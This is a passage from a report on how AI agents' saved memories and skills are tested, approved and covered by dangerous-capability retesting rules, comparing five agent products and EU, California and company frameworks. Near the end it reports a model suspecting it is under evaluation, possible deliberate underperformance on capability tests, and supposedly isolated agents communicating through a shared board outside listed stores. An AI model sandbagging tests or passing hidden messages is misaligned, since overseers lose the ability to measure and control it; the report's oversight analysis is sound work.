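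Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, also check the retrieved memories together, but with a language model that reads them alongside the request. For example, a note that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013 can help with a question about how to buy bitcoin, but it shouldn't determine the answer to "What should I invest in?" and is irrelevant to a request for help with a CV. One version of the check assesses whole memories, and another splits each memory into separate claims and preferences. The two versions reduced failures on an outside benchmark by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points.

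Both versions of the check also made the agent ignore useful preferences more often, by 7.6 and 5.3 points on the tasks that needed them. They did little to stop false memories from misleading the agent. When a memory contradicted the evidence supplied with a task, it misled the agent in 91.7% of cases without the check and in more than 82% with either version. Without memory, the agent was never misled. This is a good reason to keep false memories out of the store, even if the system checks them again later.

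### Turning the snapshots into a gate

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used snapshots to measure risk and did not test them as a gate. A company could adapt the method like this:

1. Copy the live store and add the week's candidates to the copy.
2. Run the same probes with the copy, with the incumbent store and with no memory, all in read-only mode.
3. Have a person check the answers that the AI judge flags.
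4. Promote the batch if it causes no more violations than the incumbent or the best earlier store.

The company wouldn't have to replay months of interactions, since it already has the memory store. Most of the effort would go into the probes and the human checks. Forty probes are too few for a strict gate, because even with no violations, the true violation rate on similar requests could be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 probes, or 900 answers across the three conditions. The company could reuse the answers from the no-memory condition until the underlying model changes.

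One run per probe may also be too few. In *CIMemories*, a benchmark of how models share personal information, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. Violations reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different details each time. Running every probe five times would bring the weekly total to 4,500 answers.

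If a batch fails, the company has to find the entry responsible. It could split the batch in half and rerun only the failed probes, then repeat this with whichever half fails. But if the two Northfield entries were in the same batch, splitting it might put them in different halves, and both halves would pass. The company would then have to test combinations of entries or quarantine the whole batch.

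Fixed probes allow a fair comparison from week to week, but they probably won't cover a change in the upgrade schedule. For each batch, the company would therefore also need new probes that make the agent retrieve the candidates together with related older memories. For the second Northfield entry, a test writer could search the store for "4417" and write requests from people who shouldn't learn what the matching entries reveal together. That search would miss related entries that don't share a name or number.

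The acceptance rule is also hard to set. Violation rates rose with ordinary use in most of the designs, so a gate that allowed no increase might soon reject almost every batch. A gate that allowed a small increase each week would let the losses accumulate, as in bio-creep. The company could make room for new memories by deleting old ones, or by letting each session read only the notes about its own customer. Either change could remove information the agent needs, so the company would have to test for usefulness as well as safety.

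## Human approval of memories and skills in agent products

Testing a whole memory store can take thousands of answers a week, and none of the five products compared here documents such a test as a normal step before promotion. All five let a person read what the agent has saved, before or after it takes effect. In Anthropic's Dreams and Google's Gemini CLI, candidates take effect only once someone adopts them. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw can request approval, but mostly don't by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves its notes directly. Companies change these features often, so each description below is dated.

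### Dreams: a rewritten copy of the memory

Dreams is a feature of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The agents write to a memory store as they work, and over many sessions the store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A dream is a job that cleans it up. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the process as of November 15, 2026, when the feature was still a research preview:

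1. The developer chooses a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a model to do the work. Optional instructions can tell the model what to focus on or leave unchanged.
2. The service copies the store. The model reads the memories and the session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found. This typically takes minutes to a few hours.
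3. The result is a separate store. The job never changes the original, even if it fails or the developer cancels it.
4. The developer reads the new store and can correct individual memories.
5. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions, in place of the original or alongside it, or discards it.

The new store is the candidate, and attaching it to future sessions promotes it. Rolling back is simple as long as the original store still exists, but the original would lack anything that later sessions saved in the new one.

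Developers can also skip the review. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), from the launch in May, describes a choice between automatic updates and reviewing changes first. A developer's program can attach each new store as soon as it is ready, and Anthropic's sample code uses the result of a finished dream in a new session without a review step.

The review covers only the reorganization. The agent's everyday notes enter the store without approval, so Monday's deployment file could be in use for weeks before a dream processes it. If an old memory requires the health check but recent sessions skipped it, the dream might even make things worse by replacing the requirement with the shortcut as "the latest value."

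A reorganized store is also hard to review, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Suppose one memory states that the orders database can be wiped between tests, and another warns that the live database has the same name. If the dream merges them into a shorter entry without the warning, the new entry will look reasonable. The developer can look for the cause in the dream's transcript. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from.

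### Hermes Agent's approval setting and curator

Nous Research's Hermes Agent keeps short memories in two files and longer procedures as skills. A background review adds to both after some conversations. Memories and skills each have a `write_approval` setting, which is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* (November 23, 2026) and *Skills System* (October 24, 2026).

When the setting is on, a user at the command line sees each memory the agent wants to save and answers yes or no. Memories from the background review or messaging apps wait in a queue. All changes to skills are queued too, because they are too long to read mid-conversation. The user can compare the old and new text, then approve or reject changes one at a time or all at once. Messaging apps cut off long comparisons, so someone who approves a skill change from a phone may not have seen all of it.

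A person can review all the memories in a few minutes because the two files hold only 2,200 and 1,375 characters, typically 13 to 25 entries in total. A new memory takes effect only in the next session, which leaves some time to correct it.

Even with approval off, Hermes holds the background review's edits and removals of existing memories for approval. If the entry changes while a request is waiting, Hermes does not apply the request. This guards against losing information. Nous Research removed an earlier command because models used it to swap a phrase and wiped out the other facts in the same entry. But Hermes still saves new memories from the background review without approval, and a false new memory can do as much harm as a bad edit. Nous Research recommends turning approval on if the agent has saved a wrong assumption about the user.

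A separate process called the curator keeps the skill library from growing indefinitely. Nous Research's *Curator* (October 28, 2026) describes a weekly run that starts when the agent is idle. By default, the curator marks skills as stale after 14 days without use and archives them after 30, though another passage on the same page gives 30 and 90 days. It manages only skills that the background review created or that the user has handed over.

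The curator can also have a language model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default. The user can preview a run, and Hermes takes a snapshot of the library before the run starts. A ledger stores the earlier contents of each changed file, so the user can reverse a single edit. If Hermes fails to write the ledger entry, the change still takes effect.

Lack of use is a poor measure of risk. If the background review had saved Monday's deployment procedure, the curator would keep it, because each deployment would count as a use. A procedure for restoring the database after a failure might go unused for a year, and the curator would archive it unless the user had pinned it or a scheduled job referred to it.

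### OpenClaw's move from approval to undo

OpenClaw is an agent that people can use through its own interface or messaging apps. Its Skill Workshop, which manages the skills the agent writes for itself, originally required approval. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation of May 31, 2026 described a design in which the agent saved each new skill as a proposal that later sessions could not use. By default, OpenClaw asked the user before the agent applied the proposal, then scanned it again and saved the information needed to reverse the change. Learning without a user's request was off.

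OpenClaw explained this caution in a June 3 blog post, also titled *Skill Workshop*: a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its later work.

By September the default had reversed, and a background review edited skills directly, without a scan afterwards or a saved copy. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* advised users to rely on their own backups. A weekly job also simplified, merged and deleted skills across the whole library, and if it failed halfway, its earlier edits stayed in place. OpenClaw's *Collection review* explains that automatic rollback could have overwritten changes a person was making at the same time. That is a real risk, but it doesn't justify keeping no copies, since a person could have restored skills from them selectively.

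OpenClaw has since retired the weekly job. Changes still take effect immediately by default, but OpenClaw now saves the previous version first, according to its *Skill Workshop* documentation (November 28, 2026). It keeps the last ten versions of each skill and offers an Undo button. A security scanner blocks any change in which it finds a critical problem, such as a password in the text. Each background review makes at most one change, and most make none, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning* (November 27, 2026).

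Undoing a change helps only if someone notices it. By default, OpenClaw shows a notice of the change only in its own web interface. Users can turn on notices in messaging channels other than Slack, so someone who uses the agent only through Slack might never learn that it had changed a skill.

Users who want approval first can choose "propose" mode, in which background reviews save drafts. OpenClaw doesn't announce these drafts either, and reviews stop saving new ones once 50 are waiting. The user can ask the agent to recommend which drafts to keep, which saves reading but means the agent is advising the user on its own proposals.

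The setting has not been stable. According to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, a test version in October removed propose mode and turned off background learning for anyone who had been using that mode. The mode later returned. A company that depends on such a setting should check it after every upgrade.

### Gemini CLI and Claude Code

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has the strictest approval rule of the five for memories and skills extracted from past sessions. Google's *Auto Memory* (August 14, 2026) describes an experimental feature that is off by default. When a user turns it on, a background agent reads past sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. The agent can't edit the active files. It puts draft memories and skills in an inbox, and they take effect only if the user approves them.

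Gemini CLI tells the user how many items are waiting in the inbox. The number should be small, because the background agent proposes something only when the evidence is strong. The user can make an approved skill available in one workspace or in all of them, so a doubtful skill can start in just one. When the user explicitly asks for a memory, the main agent can write it directly to a memory file without going through the inbox.

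Claude Code, by contrast, has automatic memory on by default, according to Anthropic's documentation of June 24, 2026. It saves notes in plain text files during a session. Each new session in the project loads the start of the main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and reads other notes when needed. The screen shows when Claude is writing a memory, and the user can open, edit or delete the files at any time.

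A saved note can't override the company's technical restrictions. Anthropic explains in its October 30 documentation that Claude treats memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommends a separate program, called a hook, to block an action reliably. A company could block the administrator login this way, and Monday's procedure would fail at that step even if nobody had read the file. Claude Code also has an audit command that looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and changes nothing until the user agrees. By default, it covers instruction files and skills but not automatic memory.

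The consumer Claude app lets users edit or delete memories after it saves them. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the app does not remember sensitive topics such as health unless the user allows it, and memory is off by default for Team and Enterprise customers.

| Product and date (2026) | What waits for approval | Who approves | Default | Automatic checks | How to undo a change |
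|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreams, November 15 | A reorganized copy of the memory store | The developer, or the developer's program | The copy is not in use until someone attaches it | None documented for the finished copy | Attach the original store again |
| Hermes Agent, October 24 to November 23 | All changes to memories and skills if approval is on; otherwise only background edits and removals of memories | The user | Approval off | Security scan of memories; a separate scan setting for skills | Edit or delete a memory; restore a skill from the ledger |
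| OpenClaw skills, November 27–28 | Drafts from background reviews, in propose mode only | The user | Changes take effect immediately | Security and format checks | Undo, or restore a saved version |
| Gemini CLI, August 14 | Every memory and skill extracted from past sessions | The user | Feature off; approval required when it is on | Format checks, and a trial application of skill edits | Edit the file |
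| Claude Code memory, June 24 and October 30 | Nothing | Nobody | Memory on | None documented | Edit or delete the file |

### Reading a change and testing its effect

The automatic checks in the table examine the text of a change. Gemini CLI tests whether an edit to a skill fits the existing file, but not whether the agent works better with it. OpenClaw's scanner would refuse Monday's file if it contained the administrator's password, but might find nothing wrong if the file only told the agent to fetch the password from the company's password manager.

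OpenClaw used to support a closer equivalent of a performance gate but has since removed it. In September, an added program could measure a proposed skill and the current version, then block the proposal, as OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* describes. Whoever wrote the program chose the test. Only a completed "block" verdict stopped a proposal, so the user could still apply the skill if the program crashed.

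The current version of OpenClaw has a strict check for shortening a long skill. A separate model call compares the shorter text with the original, rule by rule, to find rules that are missing, weaker or new. If problems remain after one attempt at repair, OpenClaw keeps the original. The comparison can't show how the agent will behave with the shorter skill, because OpenClaw doesn't run any tasks with it. A newly learned procedure doesn't get even this review by default, although it is more likely to introduce a harmful step.

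Zhou and colleagues find a similar gap for coding agents, where most evaluations still measure success on individual tasks, not whether saved material helps later. Companies' success stories don't fill this gap. Anthropic reports that completion rates at the legal AI company Harvey rose about sixfold with dreaming, but gives no starting rate or number of tasks. Even a reliable average wouldn't show whether a particular dream had dropped an important warning.

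Dreams would be the easiest of the five to combine with a real test, because the old and new stores exist side by side. A developer could run the same held-out tasks with read-only copies of each. Managed Agents also has a separate grader that scores work against written criteria without seeing the agent's reasoning, which could help judge the results. The developer could then decide whether to attach the new store based on its text and a list of the tasks that got better or worse.

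### What a reviewer can add

A test can't supply facts that only the user knows. Suppose an agent saves the memory "Dana approves refunds over $500", but Dana approved them last week only because the usual manager was on holiday. The session transcript supports the memory, and so would a test based on last week's tasks. Dana or a colleague would spot the mistake.

Human approval is most valuable for memories of preferences and exceptions, particularly if the reviewer can also limit a memory to one project or date. A user who once paid extra for fast delivery knows whether that should become a rule. Someone on the operations team may know that an administrator login was an emergency measure.

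Approval also makes someone accountable. Hermes records whether the curator, the agent or the user made each change to a skill. OpenClaw records an approved draft as the user's change, even though the agent wrote it. That is fair if the user read and understood the draft, but it makes the review look more careful than it was if the user rushed through many drafts.

The person who clicks "approve" may also lack the authority to do so, such as when a skill uses another team's credentials. And a user's approval doesn't protect others from that user. In the Git hook example from Mao and colleagues' study, the person who asked the agent to save the hook wanted to collect other people's passwords, and so would have approved it. A shared skill needs approval from someone responsible for everyone it affects.

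### Volume, fatigue and steps that look routine

None of these companies' documentation includes data on how many proposed memories or skills users approve, how long they spend on each, or how often an approved change later causes harm. GovMem's heavy review load and the approval boards that rarely rejected a major change give some reason for concern, but neither is a measure of how carefully one user reads an agent's drafts.

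A reviewer's attention could affect how many unsafe changes get through. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes ten changes every working day, or about 2,500 a year, and 1% of them are unsafe. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each will need about 83 hours a year. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 25 unsafe changes, five will get through. If tiredness lowers that rate to 40%, 15 will. The reviewer might not notice the decline, because approving every change would still be right 99% of the time.

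Unsafe steps are harder to spot when they resemble ordinary work. In a short file, a reviewer would notice "log in as administrator" but could miss "use the deploy profile", even if that profile has administrator rights. A skill that copies configuration files to a backup address looks sensible to a reviewer who doesn't know who owns the address. Reviewers need to see what the commands can access and where they send data, because reading the file more slowly won't reveal either.

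OpenClaw moved from approval to undo, but its documentation doesn't give users' fatigue with approving changes as a reason. Undo takes less effort when most changes are good, since people act only on the bad ones. It works well for a skill that formats a report badly, but changes with irreversible effects should still wait for approval.

A company can reduce the number of decisions reviewers face by proposing fewer memories and skills, as Gemini CLI does, and by testing each one before a person sees it. Hermes lets users approve a whole queue at once, which reduces the number of clicks but not the number of decisions. Ideally, the reviewer would see the changed lines, the session they came from, the test results and any new access to credentials or outside addresses.

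A company could also test its reviewers by adding 20 drafts with known faults to the queue over several months and counting how many they approve. It would mark these drafts so that the system never puts them into use. If the reviewers approve eight, the approval step misses about 40% of such faults, and the company can check whether the missed ones came late in the day, in long queues or in skills that looked routine.

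## When a changed agent must be tested again for dangerous capabilities

A reviewer who approves fifteen security skills over fifteen weeks may find nothing wrong with any of them and still not know what the agent can do with all fifteen. A dangerous-capability test can help the reviewer find out. It measures whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack, whether or not it would choose to. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model. The rules on repeating them mostly concern changes to the model, and none of the rules compared here mentions growth in saved memories or skills.

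### One score for a model, its tools and its saved state

To measure hacking ability, testers might give an agent 100 tasks on simulated networks, count how many it completes, and compare the result with a preset threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove the model has it. The company then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and more expensive outside evaluations.

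The score applies to the combination of model, tools and saved state that the testers ran. An agent without a command line may be able to explain an attack but not carry it out. OpenAI's highest tier of cyber risk accordingly includes what "a tool-augmented model" can do. Saved state can also add to what an agent can do. If an agent finds a way past a certain type of login page during a legitimate security audit and saves the procedure, it may then complete tasks that it failed at release.

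### The EU's code of practice

The main European text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the Act's rules for these models. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

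A provider that follows the Code does a full risk assessment before release. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include these:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies) or affordances (what its tools and setting let it do) "have changed or will change materially", for instance because of more training, additional tools or more computing power during use.
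- The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, changes materially.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs.
- One of the conditions that the provider listed in its own safety report comes about.

The Code does not mention saved memories or skills, but there is a good argument that their growth can count as a relevant change. The list contains only examples, and a new skill can change what a model can do as much as a new tool can. The Code also lists the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks" as a possible source of risk, and asks providers to monitor their models as part of any AI systems they run themselves.

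The main argument against counting skills is that the chapter covers models, not AI systems, and a folder of skills is part of the system. But under the Code, a model's risk assessment should also consider the other software around the model, as far as is reasonably foreseeable. The argument for counting skills is therefore strongest when the provider runs the agent. If a customer's agent saves skills on the customer's own computers, the provider may never see them.

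Timing is another weakness. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. A skill that an agent writes for itself would probably come under this looser rule, so the agent could already be using it when the assessment starts.

The provider must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as one that already counts as safe.

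### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets rules for developers of frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This requirement doesn't itself require the developer to test the model.

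SB 53 leaves much of the decision to the developer. WSGR Data Advisor explains that the developer's safety framework must cover the criteria that trigger updates and required disclosures. A company could therefore write that a certain amount of growth in an agent's skills counts as a substantial modification, but the law doesn't mention memories or skills.

Under the law's definition of a frontier model, however, an agent's skill library would probably not trigger a new report. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the computing total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications applied to the model". Saving a text file involves no training and leaves the model unchanged. But the framework must also address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so if the developer's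 own agents were learning to attack networks, it would have to manage that risk even if no new report were due.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code. The framework's triggers are somewhat narrower than the Code's:

| Subject | EU code of practice | OpenAI's framework |
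|---|---|---|
| Changed capabilities | Further training, additional tools or more computing power | Further training |
| Use and integration | A material change | A material increase in risk |
| Every six months | Update the report, with exceptions | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |

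The last row matters most for an agent that learns gradually. Even a small gain in capability rules out that exception under the Code's wording, while OpenAI's wording lets the company decide that the gain is too small to matter. OpenAI also says that it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's "risk profile may have materially changed". A large library of skills could be such a reason, but the framework doesn't mention skill libraries, and OpenAI can choose whether to run the tests.

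OpenAI has since added another gate. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These gates depend on a model's stage or its training, so an agent that staff have used for six months may have saved hundreds of skills without reaching another gate.

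Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a May 2025 framework for Anthropic and a September 2025 framework for Google DeepMind. The companies may have replaced these since. Anthropic's framework, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, compared a model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. It called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or once six months of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Saved skills could arguably count among those improvements, though the policy didn't name them.

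Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 relied on early-warning tests, with an alert threshold set so that a model should cross it before becoming dangerous. The framework didn't name growth in an agent's memories or skills as a reason to repeat the tests. Repeated tests could still detect the effect of that growth if the testers included the memories and skills.

| Rule | Does growth in memories or skills trigger a new assessment? |
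|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Not mentioned, but arguably yes if the effect is material |
| SB 53 | Not mentioned, and probably no |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not mentioned, but arguable if the growth materially increases risk |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | No, the trigger is a move to the next stage |
| Anthropic's policy of May 2025 | Not mentioned, but arguable under the six-month rule |
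| Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 | Not mentioned, though repeated tests could detect the effect |

### Fifteen small steps to a threshold

Words such as "materially" and "substantially" do not specify what a change is compared with. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks at release, and the company has decided that a score of 50 would be dangerous. The agent then learns one security skill a week, such as finding outdated software or testing for weak passwords. Each skill is useful for protecting the company's own network and adds 2 points to the score.

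The company repeats the full test only if a single promotion raises the score by more than 5 points, which never happens because each promotion adds only 2. After 15 promotions the score is 20 + 15 × 2 = 50, and the agent has reached the threshold without a second full test. Small gains add up here as small approved losses do in bio-creep, and a gate that checks only for regressions would approve every promotion.

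A test every six months would also come too late. At one promotion a week, the agent reaches the threshold of 50 in week 15, but the next scheduled test is in week 26. The agent could spend 11 weeks above the threshold before anyone noticed.

Real scores rarely rise this evenly. Suppose an attack requires an agent to complete five steps. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the attack in about 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). If saved skills raise its success at each step to 90%, it completes the attack in about 59%. Most of that rise comes as success at each step nears 90%, so a test that counts only complete attacks gives little warning. Scoring each step separately would show the progress earlier.

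### Testing the whole state and keeping a fixed baseline

One remedy is to test the agent with everything it has saved, using a read-only copy of the live state, as in snapshot testing. This can reveal what the agent can do by combining its skills. The testers have to let the agent search its library as it normally would, because a skill it never retrieves during the test can't affect the score. They also need a version of the model that refuses as little as possible, since a refusal can hide an ability. Under the Code, providers should give their evaluation teams such a version where appropriate.

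To decide when to test the whole state, the company can measure change from the last full assessment instead of from the last promotion. With the same 5-point limit, the third skill would trigger a full test, because it would bring the score to 26, up from 20 at the last full assessment. If each full test set a new baseline, every third skill would trigger another full test. The fifteenth skill would trigger the fifth test, and the company could hold that skill back if it tested before promotion.

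The Code already uses a fixed baseline in one place. A provider can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. But the reference model must have completed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared, which makes it harder to justify a long series of small increases by comparing each model only with its predecessor. Chen and colleagues similarly want evaluators to check both each update and the whole series, because individually acceptable choices can add up to drift.

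A fixed baseline also makes the change easier to measure. With 100 tasks, a score of 20 has a standard error of about 4 points, so a single test can't reliably detect a 2-point gain. Chance might trigger the original 5-point rule in some weeks, but the rule would not be a reliable warning. A 30-point rise since the last full assessment would be easy to detect.

### Light tests at each promotion, full tests less often

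The company still has to know roughly how much the score has risen, and a full test after every promotion would be slow. The Code addresses this by combining full assessments with lighter ones, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the provider chooses. The trigger points can depend on time, computing power, user access or what the model can use. A provider could also make the promotion of a skill a trigger point. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, but their results can lead to one.

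The company in the example could adopt these rules:

1. It runs the 100 automated tasks on the whole agent before each promotion.
2. It does a full assessment when the score has risen by 10 points since the last one, or after six months, whichever comes first.
3. It stops promoting security skills at a score of 40, until a full assessment shows that the risk is acceptable or the company has added safeguards.

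At one skill a week, the company would run full assessments in weeks 5 and 10, at scores of 30 and 40. The agent would stop 10 points short of the threshold, a margin the company needs because the light scores are noisy and may understate what the agent can do. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment".

The light test checks only for the dangers its tasks represent. A hacking test wouldn't show that an agent in a laboratory had learned to troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus, so the company would need a separate set of tasks for each serious risk its agent could plausibly pose. The periodic full assessment could then look for risks the light tests leave out.

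An agent that reaches the threshold may still be able to keep its useful skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" dangerous capability before deploying it. At the more serious "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The company in the example could likewise keep the agent's security skills but restrict the agent to the company's own network, as long as it tested whether the restriction worked.

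### What repeated tests cost

The obvious objection to repeated assessment is the time it takes. The Code says that evaluators should have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. At 20 days each, full assessments of all 15 skills in the example would take the company 300 business days, although the agent learned those skills in 15 weeks. The two assessments under the combined rules would take 40 business days. Repeating an existing test should also take less time than designing a new one, and the Code lets providers reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

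The cost of retesting is easier to justify as an agent approaches a threshold. An agent that completes 2 of 100 test tasks needs much less frequent testing than one that completes 40. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Monitoring isn't the same as testing, but this suggests that a leading company will accept a substantial cost when it considers the danger close enough.

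Most companies that use agents couldn't run these tests themselves, because they lack the experts and can't obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A model provider couldn't copy and test the private files of thousands of customers either, but it could have experts write the most helpful skills they can for the dangerous tasks, then test the model with all of them before release. If the model still clearly fails at the tasks, ordinary customers' skills are unlikely to make it dangerous. If it succeeds, the provider has to control or monitor what agents save.

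### Low scores from weak tests

A low score means little if the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the agent's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing each task in one attempt. With five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 67%. A tester who allows only one attempt would report a score of about 20%, which greatly understates what an attacker with time to retry could get the agent to do.

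The Code requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and to give it the tools it will have in normal use. They can also change its instructions, give it more computing time or fine-tune it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records some of these practices, including flexible limits on the length of cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests of weapons-related knowledge.

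Even so, testers may miss the approach that works. OpenAI treats a one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". An agent that keeps notes makes this worse because it can go on searching for better methods long after testing ends. Thousands of users may also give it problems that no tester considered. A skill that raises the score by 10 points may therefore reveal an ability the model had at release but the test failed to draw out.

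Weak elicitation can produce a low score, so a low score isn't enough reason to promote a change. But tests with the same tasks, time limit and number of attempts can show whether the agent is improving. When the evidence is unclear, the company can require proof of safety. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule that out.

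The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspected it was being tested for capabilities could deliberately do badly.

### State outside the listed stores

Testing the whole state works only if the company knows where all of it is. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described supposedly isolated agents that had communicated through a shared message board. A coding agent can also leave instructions in more ordinary places, such as a code comment, a support ticket or a file on a shared drive, and find them weeks later. A test that copied only the official memory and skill folders would miss those instructions.

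The company can reduce this problem by listing every place where the agent can write and a later session can read, then including those places in the test copy or blocking access to them in normal use. To check for places it has missed, it could give the agent new problems, empty all the listed stores, and give the same problems to a fresh session. If the second session did clearly better over many such trials, information would probably be passing between sessions outside the listed stores. The company would then have to find out how before relying on the agent's test score.
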